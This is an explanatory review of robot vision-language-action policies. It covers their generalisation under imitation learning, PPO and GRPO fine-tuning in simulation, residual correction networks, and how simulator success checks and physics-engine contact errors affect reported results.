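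Extra demonstrations help with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. The resulting model's success rate under camera changes was 92.8%, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on all four standard suites. With changed starting poses, it was only 30.3%, compared with 21.7%. A likely reason is that a new starting pose requires a different movement, while a new camera angle changes only the image. π0.5 reached 74.6% on starting poses without any of these demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues continued training π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data for 10,000 steps, its score on the Spatial suite fell from 91.0% to 88.4%.

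The layout scores in the table overstate how well models handle moved targets, because that category also includes added clutter, which many models can ignore. LIBERO-PRO has a harder version in which objects swap places, so replaying a demonstrated movement always fails. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5's scores after such swaps as 20% on the Spatial suite, 17% on Object and 38% on Goal.

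### Changed goals

LIBERO-Plus rewords the instruction but keeps the goal, so a policy that ignores language can still score well. LIBERO-PRO replaces the object named in the instruction with another object from the same scene. On these tasks, OpenVLA and π0 score 0% in all four suites, and π0.5 scores 0% or 1%.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images, each with its own action, but only one instruction. If the scene alone is enough to predict what the demonstrator did, the network can reduce its loss without using the instruction. Their remedy still uses imitation, but in two stages. The part of the network that produces actions first learns from images without instructions, and then the whole network trains with the instructions included.

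The best version has an average success rate of 27% across LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5. On changed tasks, it reaches 62% in the Spatial suite but only 12 to 20% in the other three. It does worse than π0.5 on the Goal suite with moved objects (10% against 38%), which Xu and colleagues attribute largely to trouble avoiding obstacles. A better training order evidently recovers some ability to follow new instructions, but most attempts still fail.

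Another approach is to have a general-purpose language model write a program for the task, which learned robot skills then carry out. Xu and colleagues include one such system, CaP-X. On changed tasks it scores 14% on Spatial, 18% on Object and 17% on Goal, where π0.5 is at or near zero. The language model can plan from an instruction that mentions "tomato sauce", but the robot still has to find and grasp the bottle. There is little evidence on such systems. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) compares 44 robot policies across simulated benchmarks, and only three are agents built on language models.

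Despite its near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 can often connect words with objects. Xu and colleagues also tested it on a pick-and-place benchmark that randomises layouts, viewpoints and instructions, so the robot has to use the words even for familiar objects. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with familiar objects, 70% with unfamiliar objects and 86% with unfamiliar containers, but only 50% with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar environment. Much of its failure on LIBERO-PRO therefore probably comes from fine-tuning on a few tasks in nearly fixed scenes, which rewards the shortcut.

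### How many demonstrations a model needs

A standard score also does not show how much a model had learned before fine-tuning. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six models (π0, π0.5 and four generations of NVIDIA's GR00T) on different numbers of LIBERO demonstrations. They did 120 fine-tuning runs and more than 550,000 simulated attempts.

With the full Spatial set of 432 demonstrations, five of the six models reached 97 to 99%, and GR00T N1 reached 84%. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, π0.5 reached 94%, but the rest of those five fell to 73% (GR00T N1.5), 63% (π0), 61% (GR00T N1.7) and 31% (GR00T N1.6). On the Long suite, π0.5 reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, while the best of the other models reached 56% with 100.

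These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever saved version of the model scored best on the test attempts themselves. They also come from standard LIBERO tasks, so they do not measure success in altered scenes. But five demonstrations cover far fewer object positions than 43, and the model has to handle the rest using what it learned earlier. π0 and π0.5 have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in pretraining, so pretraining is the most plausible cause of the gap between their results.

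Newer models do not necessarily need fewer demonstrations. GR00T N1.5 needed fewer than N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four suites, although NVIDIA reports that each generation performs better than the last without fine-tuning. Chand and Villa Floran also froze the vision-language part of each model, so that fine-tuning changed only the part that produces actions. π0.5 then fell from 97% to 74% on Spatial, level with π0, and from 98% to 47% on Long. GR00T N1.5 and its successors changed by at most six points. π0.5's gains from pretraining thus seem to depend partly on adjusting its vision and language layers to the new task. Chand and Villa Floran warn that this evidence is only correlational, because the released models differ in many ways at once.

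### How far broad pretraining reaches

The best argument that imitation can take a robot well beyond its demonstrations is that pretraining is also imitation. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scores 31 points more than π0 overall and 69 points more when starting poses change. π0.5's pretraining combines data from many kinds of robots with web data and examples of how to break a task into steps. Its training also blocks the action part's training signal from altering the vision-language part, so the data may not explain the whole gain. But neither model's training rewarded success in a simulator.

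Physical Intelligence's 2025 report on its own model, π0.5, describes a test further from the training scenes, in which mobile robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Many of the objects were also new, but the data covered the same kinds of chores. In the terms used here, the robots succeeded from unfamiliar states but did not perform a new task.

Other tests on real robots show that a model that copes with new homes can still be unreliable at a given task. On RoboChallenge, a public platform that runs submitted models on physical robots, π0.5 completed 12.7% of attempts at 11 tabletop tasks with one type of arm. StarVLA-α completed 33.6%, even though its training included demonstrations from the benchmark.

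Pretraining on more robot data can also lower a model's success rate. Ye and colleagues pretrained StarVLA-α on about 233,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment before fine-tuning it, and its success rate on a set of humanoid tabletop tasks fell from 53.8% to 27.8%. Pretraining on a different collection, recorded partly with the same robots as RoboTwin 2.0, raised the RoboTwin score from 50.3% to 63.6% when fine-tuning data were scarce, but lowered the humanoid score to 35.4%. The RoboTwin gain almost disappeared when the model was fine-tuned on about ten times as many RoboTwin demonstrations.

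Starting from a pretrained vision-language model helped more reliably. In a version of StarVLA-α trained on several benchmarks at once, starting from random weights instead cut the LIBERO score from 97.8% to 77.5% and halved the humanoid score. Images and text from the web contain no robot actions, but training on them can teach a network to recognise objects, such as a mug, that never appear in its robot demonstrations.

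Ye and colleagues then tested how well this holds on a real arm. In a waste-sorting task, success was 87.5% with familiar objects and 85.0% with new ones. When the robot had to pick up an egg of a named colour, success was 77.1% under familiar conditions, 68.0% with new colours and 81.9% with new positions. The third task was to put an egg into a given cell of a four-by-four carton, such as "line 2, column 4". Success fell from 91.3% to 68.8% for row and column combinations that were not in the training data.

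The carton test is the most informative of these because it tests new combinations of familiar parts. A policy that had memorised one movement per instruction would have failed on the unseen cells, but this one filled more than two thirds of them, so it had presumably learned something about rows and columns separately. The unseen cells were still within a small grid and needed the same kind of movement as the others, so the test provides little evidence about more distant positions or different skills.

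### Whether imitation stays within its data

If "its data" means the fine-tuning demonstrations, the claim is false. π0.5 succeeds in most LIBERO-Plus scenes without fine-tuning on any of them, and StarVLA-α sorts objects that were not in its demonstrations. In many of these cases, imitation alone lets the model recover from unfamiliar states. When a method improves on OpenVLA in such scenes, a better-pretrained imitation model might therefore do just as well.

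If it means all the training data, the claim is much harder to test, because a large pretraining collection may well contain similar camera angles and arm poses. The results fit a looser version of the claim, that imitation works in new situations when they resemble something in the wider data and fails when the fine-tuning data allow a shortcut. More demonstrations of the same kind may not remove that limit. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of adding them levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations.

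Imitation-trained models perform worst on new tasks, even when the task only requires a familiar movement towards a different object. The egg carton result and the 62% success rate on one LIBERO-PRO suite show that these models can recombine what they have learned, but neither result involves a skill that nobody demonstrated. The tests record only success rates, so they cannot show whether a model used a new method to complete a task.

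## How reinforcement learning in simulation retrains a model

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder predicts that robot learning will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which for robots will happen in simulation. By his account, language model developers trained ever larger networks to predict web text up to 2023, then added carefully chosen examples, many from paid experts. Since 2024, they have also rewarded models for correctly solving problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. According to Vedder, most training compute now goes into this kind of reinforcement learning.

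A model trained by imitation to predict the next word does better on average by guessing confidently than by hedging, because a confident guess usually shares more of the right answer's form. In conversation it then treats its own wrong statements as evidence. Vedder regards this as causal confusion, the same fault as in the network that braked when the dashboard light came on. Rewarding outcomes discourages both habits, since a model that can't correct a false start rarely reaches the right answer. Robots trained by imitation are also unreliable, and having people correct them on every new task, as DAgger requires, would take far too much labour. Vedder is therefore confident that the winning method will go from the real world into a traditional simulator and back.

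Vedder concedes one weakness in the analogy, which is that robotics is "science rich and data poor". No source of robot movement data compares to the web, so reinforcement learning has to start from a weaker policy, which earns rewards less often. This gap may be narrowing, since Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model whose pretraining included first-person human data and recordings of remotely controlled robots, can perform basic robot tasks without further training.

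Success is also harder to check in a simulator than in mathematics. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct everywhere, but a grasp that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot. The history of language models is therefore good evidence that rewarding outcomes can repair faults left by imitation, but much weaker evidence that outcomes in a simulator will match those on a real robot.

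### One training iteration

Reinforcement learning repeats the same cycle, often hundreds of times:

1. Start many simulated scenes at once, with the objects in varied positions.
2. Let the policy attempt the task in each scene, with some randomness in its actions so that the attempts differ.
3. Score every rollout, for example with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Compute an advantage for each action, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected.
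5. Change the network's weights so that actions with positive advantages become more probable and actions with negative ones less probable. Then collect new rollouts with the changed policy.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, trained π0 on LIBERO's Spatial tasks in 64 simulated scenes running in parallel. In each training cycle, the policy acted for 240 steps in every scene and repeated this eight times before its weights changed, for a total of 122,880 steps. π0 carried out five actions for each new set of images, so those steps came from 24,576 decisions. The training program then went through the decisions four times in batches of 2,048, changing the weights slightly after each batch, for a total of 48 updates. A full run of 500 cycles takes about 61 million simulated steps.

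### Computing advantages

Most of this work uses the algorithms PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they compute advantages. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an additional output, the critic, to estimate $V(s)$, the reward still to come from state $s$. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the usual advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\big[r_{t+k}+\gamma V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\big]$$

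The bracket measures how much the expected return changed in a single step. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.6 while the gripper descends towards a bowl and 0.2 just after the fingers close on air. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the bracket is about −0.4 at the missed grasp, long before the attempt times out. The factor $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the sum reaches. *π_RL* uses $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, which give a change 50 decisions later a weight of less than 5%, so the quality of the advantages depends heavily on the critic.

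PPO then compares the new policy with the old one that collected the rollouts. If $\rho_t$ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy, the objective gains nothing from raising it above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. The objective is clipped because rollouts from the old policy don't reliably show how well a very different policy would perform.

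GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without a critic. It runs a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting state and compares their total rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of its rewards. Every action in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. In the version that Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, used on robots, the objective is

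$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\right]$$

where $|a_i|$ is the number of action tokens in the rollout.

Li and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts. If two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433 when computed by dividing by the group size $G$, as *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge* (2026) does. Each success then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one rollout succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes count for more.

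A successful rollout may contain a pointless detour, and the actions in that detour also get +1.73. Over many groups, pointless actions should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their positive and negative values should largely cancel out, but this takes a lot of rollouts.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group yields no gradient. A policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts fails all eight about two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues discard both kinds of group and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, so a weak policy has to make many attempts for each one it can learn from.

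### What changes when the model controls a robot

A language model can write a whole answer to a mathematics problem without new input, but a robot policy needs new images after every chunk of actions, because its actions change the scene. The simulator has to compute the physics and render those images before the policy can continue. *RL-VLA³* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with π0.5 in ManiSkill, the model takes 9 seconds to produce a batch of 640 actions and the simulator takes 22 seconds to compute their effects. A faster model would therefore save less than a third of the time spent collecting rollouts.

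The simulator and the model can also slow each other down. ManiSkill runs on graphics processors and competes with the model for memory, while LIBERO runs its physics on ordinary processors and can leave the graphics processors idle. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits the simulated scenes into two sets, so that the model chooses actions for one set while the simulator runs the other. In ManiSkill this made training 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as giving each component its own processors. It didn't help with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, because that model outputs a chunk of actions at once and the simulator must carry them out one by one, so the model spends most of its time waiting with or without the split.

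Sun and colleagues went further and ran simulation, action selection and training without any of them waiting for the others, which raised the number of simulated steps per second by up to 85%. As a result, some rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, but in their three comparisons of learning curves this made no visible difference to how much the policy learned per step.

GRPO compares attempts from the same starting state, so it benefits especially from a simulator's ability to restore a scene exactly. A person resetting a real scene cannot put a cup back in precisely the same place for each of eight attempts.

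### Getting probabilities out of the model

Both algorithms require a policy that can produce different actions in the same situation, and both use the probability of each action. Token outputs provide for this. With OpenVLA, the training program can sample a bin for each of an action's seven numbers and multiply the seven probabilities to get the action's probability. OpenVLA-OFT's regression output allows neither sampling nor computing probabilities, so Li and colleagues replaced it with token outputs and repeated the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

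The same update changes $\rho$ more when the multiplication covers a chunk of actions instead of one. Suppose an update makes every chosen token 1% more probable. For one action, $\rho$ rises to 1.07, which is inside the usual clip range. For a chunk of eight actions, or 56 tokens, it rises to 1.75, which is far outside. Zang and colleagues' software can compute probabilities per token, per action or per chunk. They found that PPO learned better when the critic gave a separate estimate for each action in a chunk instead of one for the whole chunk.

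Flow models such as π0 are harder to handle. Their output does vary, because each chunk starts from fresh random noise, but every refinement step after that is deterministic. To find the probability of the finished chunk, one would have to work out how much the network stretches or compresses the space of possible chunks on the way. Chen and colleagues point out that such calculations are inaccurate when a model takes only a few refinement steps. Their solution is to add a little new noise during refinement. If $v$ is the direction that the network predicts and $\delta$ the step size, a noisy step in its simplest form is

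$$A^{\tau+\delta}\sim\mathcal N\big(A^{\tau}+v\,\delta,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, so its probability density has a standard formula. Multiplying the densities of all the steps gives the density of the whole path from noise to chunk, which training uses in place of the probability of the chunk itself.

For example, suppose a single number is drawn from a distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, and the draw is 0.40. If the advantage is positive, training moves the mean towards 0.40. Moving it to 0.31 makes the same draw about 10% more probable, so $\rho$ for this step is about 1.10.

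Chen and colleagues tried two versions. In Flow-Noise, a small extra network learns how much noise to add, and they remove this network after training. Flow-SDE uses a preset noise level and corrects the predicted direction so that, in theory, the noisy steps produce the same range of chunks as the original model. It can restrict the noise to one randomly chosen step per chunk, which doubles the training speed. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 57.6% of LIBERO attempts. Further training with Flow-Noise raised this to 97.6%, and with Flow-SDE to 96.1%.

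More noise makes more attempts fail but can speed up learning. Before reinforcement learning, π0 succeeded in 65% of attempts on the Spatial tasks without added noise, but in only 47% at the highest of three noise levels. After 100 training steps at that level, it reached 98% in noise-free tests, compared with 73% after training at the lowest level. With little noise, the policy tries few new actions and the updates become unstable. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.02 and the draw 0.32, the same shift of the mean to 0.31 would make the draw 45% more probable, well beyond the clip limit.

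Other flow-based projects use the same construction with small changes. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), the policy predicts 50 actions but carries out the first five, and the density includes only those five. The policy also keeps its noise during tests because it is meant to go on learning after training.

### What the updates change inside a flow model

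Chen and colleagues kept the vision-language part of π0 fixed and trained only the part that generates actions, about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion weights. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO concentrates the changes to the action-generating part in its timestep modules, which encode how far the refinement from noise to action has progressed. These modules receive no images, words or information about progress on the task.

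To test how much the timestep modules matter, Oh and colleagues took a π0.5 model that PPO had improved from 42.2% to 89.1% success on ManiSkill and reset all its other action weights to their values before PPO. It still succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. When they instead reset the timestep modules and kept the other changes, success fell to 49.4%. The timestep modules accounted for much less of the gain in GR00T N1.5, which had improved from 54.4% to 90.3% on LIBERO but reached 61.3% when it kept only the changes to those modules.

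Most of π0.5's improvement therefore comes from an adjustment that is the same for every image and instruction. Its effect on the arm can still differ between scenes, because the adjustment acts on signals that depend on the image. But such a change seems more likely to make existing movements more accurate than to add a movement for one particular situation.

### PPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues started from OpenVLA after its warm-up on 140 demonstrations. They compared the algorithms on a simulated pick-and-place task and found PPO consistently better. Their PPO recipe needs little computation by the standards of the field, converging in about 42 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Much of the saving comes from letting the critic share the policy's network, with a small added network that estimates the value from the internal signal at the first action token. A critic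 with its own large network learned about as well but trained 35% more slowly and needed 81 gigabytes of memory instead of 44.

They also trained small added matrices instead of OpenVLA's full set of weights and went through each batch of rollouts only once. Further passes took almost proportionally more time and brought no benefit.

GRPO struggled to learn the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that its advantage estimates become unstable because each robot action changes the situation for all later ones. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse recorded attempts, also did worse than PPO. The researchers suggest that sparse rewards make these attempts hard to rank, and that the attempts differ too much from the situations the policy encounters when it acts.

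Yet with their modified GRPO, Li and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate from 91.0% to 99.1% on LIBERO and from 38.3% to 68.8% on 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. Besides discarding uniform groups, they sampled actions more randomly, allowed larger increases in an action's probability, and removed standard GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The two results are compatible if GRPO works but PPO works better, and experiments that ran both on the same tasks support this:

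| Success (%) | Before | GRPO | PPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 53.9 | 84.4 | 96.1 | Zang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ManiSkill | 28.1 | 94.1 | 97.7 | Zang and colleagues |
| π0, LIBERO | 57.6 | 90.0 | 96.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 77.1 | 91.5 | 97.9 | Chen and colleagues |

PPO outperforms GRPO every time, but GRPO also brings large gains, even in ManiSkill, where Zang and colleagues used pick-and-place tasks much like those of Liu and colleagues. The kind of task therefore can't fully explain why GRPO did so badly in the earlier comparison. Implementation details probably matter a lot. When Zang and colleagues trained OpenVLA in ManiSkill with GRPO and kept groups of rollouts that had all succeeded or all failed, performance collapsed around step 400. Discarding these groups largely prevented the collapse. Two other changes, ignoring actions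 after the task is complete and adjusting for rollout length, helped on LIBERO's Goal tasks but not clearly in ManiSkill.

The formula Liu and colleagues give for GRPO may be another reason it did worse than PPO. It normalises only non-zero rewards, so a rollout that earns no reward has an advantage of zero, whereas the version in *SimpleVLA-RL* would give it a negative advantage. Training therefore doesn't make the actions in a complete failure less likely. This can't fully explain the gap either, because PPO also outperformed a variant they tried that counts the zeros.

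PPO's remaining lead probably comes from the critic, which can pick out a missed grasp in the middle of a long attempt. For π0.5, PPO's lead over GRPO was only 0.2 points on LIBERO's Object tasks but 15 points on the Long ones, which fits this explanation. The results for π0 fit it less well, since the largest gap was on the Goal tasks. A critic also has to learn before it is useful. In ManiSkill, both models got worse at first, which Chen and colleagues attribute to bad estimates from the still-untrained critic.

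### Small policies that correct a frozen model

Instead of changing the large model, one can freeze it and train a small network to correct its actions. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) traces this idea, residual reinforcement learning, to work from 2019 on simpler controllers. In its basic form, the robot carries out

$$a_t=a_t^{\text{VLA}}+\alpha\,a_t^{\text{RL}}$$

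where $a_t^{\text{VLA}}$ is the frozen model's action, $a_t^{\text{RL}}$ the small network's correction and $\alpha$ a fixed number that limits its size. The small network only has to learn where the large model goes wrong. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a test of this reasoning with a frozen VLA, in which a small network that ignored the model's action and chose its own did consistently worse than one that corrected it.

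In *VLaRL*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained such a correction entirely in simulation for tasks that depend on precise contact, such as pressing a button or pushing a block. The small network receives the VLA's internal summary of the images and instruction, the action the VLA proposes, and the gripper's position and state. It also receives the force on the robot's wrist, which can indicate contact that the cameras miss. Its corrections start close to zero, so at first the robot behaves almost exactly as it would with the VLA alone.

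Training took 60,000 simulated steps per policy, about a thousandth of the 61 million in the π0 example. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because each policy learned a single task, with rewards for partial progress and guidance from 32 demonstrations. But a small network is also much easier to train. Saito and colleagues could use TD3, which stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO needs new rollouts for each cycle. Zang and colleagues call stable training of whole VLAs with algorithms like TD3 an open problem.

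The VLAs in this experiment had learned from real images, so they worked less well on simulated ones. Saito and colleagues added a network that converts a VLA's internal summaries of simulated images into ones that resemble its summaries of real images. For Flower, one of the two VLAs they tested, this network alone raised success at block pushing in simulation from 32.5% to 42.5%. The learned corrections raised it further to 67.5%.

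They set $\alpha$ to 0.10, which limits each correction to a tenth of the action's normalised scale. If a full-size action moves the gripper 25.6 millimetres, the correction can add or subtract at most about 2.6 millimetres per step. That may be enough to centre a finger on a button, and small corrections can add up over several steps. But if the VLA reaches for a bowl to lift it, corrections of this size are unlikely to make the arm push the bowl instead.

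In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) allow larger changes by having the small network output a complete chunk of its own, with the VLA's proposed chunk as an input. They first fine-tune the VLA on as little as one demonstration, after which it may succeed in only 2 to 5% of attempts, and then freeze it. The small network first learns to copy the VLA's proposals. A critic learns to estimate how good a chunk is in a given state, using data that overrepresents successful attempts. The program then samples several chunks from the small network, shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and trains the network to reproduce the shifted chunks.

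This freedom is risky because a bad correction can spoil an action that would have worked. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a safeguard in which the critic compares the original action with the corrected one before the robot moves.

DSRL leaves even the final action to the frozen base policy. *BEE* (2026) describes it as searching for starting noise from which the policy generates better actions. The policy could have produced any of these actions by chance, so DSRL can make a rare success common but cannot add actions the policy is unable to generate. Kowshik and colleagues' method has no such strict limit, and it did much better than steering methods when the base policy rarely succeeded. But its gains mostly extended to object positions near those it had practised, and situations that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

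## How a physics simulator judges success

Each training update depends on judging whether an attempt succeeded, and the π0 run described above involves roughly 256,000 attempts. Simulation makes it possible to judge that many because the simulator already tracks the position, orientation and speed of every object, and which surfaces touch, in order to compute motion. A short program can use these data to determine whether the robot has completed the task. On real robots, judging success often takes human work. For π*0.6, a later Physical Intelligence model that learns from its own attempts, people labelled the attempts as successes or failures.

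### A success check, line by line

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. A check for this task could look as follows (the tolerances are illustrative, not RoboTwin's own):

```
function can_is_beside_pot(state):
    distance = horizontal distance from can centre to pot centre
    tilt     = angle between the can's axis and the vertical

    beside   = 12 cm <= distance <= 18 cm
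    upright  = tilt < 10 degrees
    on_table = can's base is within 5 mm of the table top
    at_rest  = can's speed < 1 cm per second
    released = gripper is open and does not touch the can

    return beside and upright and on_table and at_rest and released
```

If the pot is 18 cm wide and the can 6 cm, they touch when their centres are 12 cm apart, so the rule allows a gap of up to 6 cm. Without the speed condition, a can sliding past the pot would count as a success, because the benchmark programs stop an attempt as soon as the check passes. Without the last condition, the arm could succeed by holding the can beside the pot and never letting go.

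This rule measures only the distance between the two objects, so a robot could still pass by dragging the pot to the can. A designer can prevent this by comparing the pot's position with its starting position, but only after thinking of the possibility.

Success checks in actual simulators are about as short. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_t* defines a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target, and it counts a success when the block covers 90% of the target's area. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, note that RoboTwin's checks use the gripper opening that the policy commanded, which may differ from the opening the gripper reached. A gripper that jammed while opening could count as open.

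### Turning the check into a reward

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li et al.) uses the simulator's success-or-failure result directly as the reward. Every action token in an attempt receives 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Liu and colleagues reward an intermediate step in their pick-and-place task. The policy earns 0.1 for grasping the correct object and continuing to hold it, and 1.0 for placing it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward to train π0.5 to put an object in a bowl. The policy earns 0.2 when it grasps the object and 1 when it places it, and loses 0.4 if the object leaves the bowl afterwards.

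The totals below assume that each milestone pays once and that the final check accepts an object however it arrived.

| Course of the attempt | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never grasps the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot grasps it but drops it beside the container | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Robot grasps it and places it in the container | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
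| Robot gets it into the container without grasping | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A small reward for grasping helps when successes are rare, because it distinguishes an attempt that got halfway from one that achieved nothing. It also slightly favours grasping over other methods. A robot that tips or pushes the object into the container loses 9% of the reward in Liu and colleagues' scheme and 17% in Shi and colleagues'. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure favours no particular method, so Li and colleagues' policy lost nothing when it began pushing a can that its demonstrators had grasped.

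All of these are sparse rewards. A dense reward instead changes at almost every step, usually with some distance. When Shi and colleagues train OpenVLA on the same bowl task, they use a dense reward built from the term

$$1-\tanh(10\,d)$$

where $d$ is a distance that should shrink, such as the one between the object and the bowl. With distances in metres, the term is about 0.04 at 20 centimetres, 0.54 at 5 centimetres and 0.90 at 1 centimetre. A dropped object therefore earns more the closer it lands to the bowl. A plausible reason for using this with OpenVLA is that it was much weaker than π0.5 before reinforcement learning and would have earned a sparse reward less often. Because the two models had different rewards on this task, their results do not show how much the dense one helped.

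For the other three tasks, both models trained with dense rewards, and each task needed its own formula. For opening a drawer, the reward increases as the gripper nears the handle. The robot then receives up to 2 in proportion to how far the drawer is open, and 5 once the drawer is almost fully open. The reward for approaching the handle becomes constant when the drawer starts to move, because otherwise it could conflict with the reward for pulling. For closing the drawer, the formula adds a reward for each bit of progress and subtracts a small penalty for time.

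Such reward formulas include the designer's idea of how to do the task. In Shi and colleagues' cube-pushing task, the first reward is for bringing the gripper to a particular point behind the cube. A policy that dragged the cube from above could still reach the goal, but it would miss part of this reward.

Dense rewards can also encourage a robot not to finish its task, depending on when attempts end. In the cube task, the reward is up to about 2 per step before success and 3 for each step in which the cube is past the goal line. Finishing is clearly better if attempts continue after success, but if they end at the first success, a policy could collect more reward by keeping the cube just short of the line for two steps than by pushing it over.

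Li and colleagues avoid process rewards, which are rewards for intermediate progress, because designers have to craft them by hand and they do not transfer between tasks. Each task also needs its own success rule, but benchmarks such as LIBERO and RoboTwin already supply one. The drawback is that near misses get no reward. Under the can-and-pot rule, a robot that leaves the can 18.1 centimetres from the pot gets the same reward as one that never touches the can.

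### The comparison with checking a proof

People often compare this kind of reward to checking a mathematical proof, since both replace human judgement with a program. The comparison works in one respect, because each program verifies only the statement somebody wrote down. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that isn't quite the one the mathematician had in mind, just as the can-and-pot rule can count moving the pot as success.

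A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step and rejects a proof if any step is invalid. The checks in the benchmarks that Zhou, Wu and colleagues examined use only the final state, not how the robot reached it, which is closer to comparing a student's final answer with an answer key. The can-and-pot rule would pass a robot that squeezed the can hard enough to crush a real one or knocked over a glass on the way. A designer could add limits on force, since the simulator already computes contact forces, but this would bring back some of the design work that sparse rewards were meant to avoid. Some damage also never appears in the simulated state, such as dents in Shi and colleagues' simulator, which treats every object as rigid.

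How a robot completes a task is easy to neglect outside simulation too. In their tests on a real arm, Shi and colleagues counted completed tasks and ignored the quality of the motion. Zhou, Wu and colleagues mention a 2026 project, SafeVLA-Bench, that adds a safety specification to existing benchmarks and reports the successes that violate it.

A physics simulator differs most from a proof checker in how reliable its rules are. A proof checker uses a small logic that mathematicians have studied closely, whereas a physics engine approximates contact between objects, and its approximations can be wrong. If the engine computes the state incorrectly, even a carefully written success check can give the wrong result.

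### Verdicts based on false contacts

Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that this happens often in certain tasks. They built a tool called SimuGuard that records every physics step of a benchmark run, flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot could move them, and replays the attempt with one setting changed.

In one attempt on the RoboTwin benchmark, the model LingBot-VA lowers a can into a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. Video doesn't reveal the cause because the jump happens between two camera frames.

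The fault lies in PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine. To find the distance between two objects, PhysX works with small triangles and discards those whose area is too close to zero. In the version RoboTwin uses, the threshold corresponds to about 1.7 square centimetres, which is larger than some of the triangles that arise at a thin basket wall. When the engine discards those triangles, it calculates that the can and the wall overlap, typically by 21.5 millimetres. In the attempts that were traced, the pieces concerned were actually about 15 millimetres apart. The engine removes the false overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. A later version of PhysX lowers the threshold to about 0.06 square millimetres.

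These errors can make the simulator count a success as a failure or a failure as a success. On five tasks with thin-walled containers or bowls, LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures contained such an error. In replays that limited how fast the engine could push objects apart, 21 of them became successes. Another 19 attempts had counted as successes despite an error, sometimes because the can flew up and landed back in the basket, and 10 of these became failures when replayed. With the engine repaired, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

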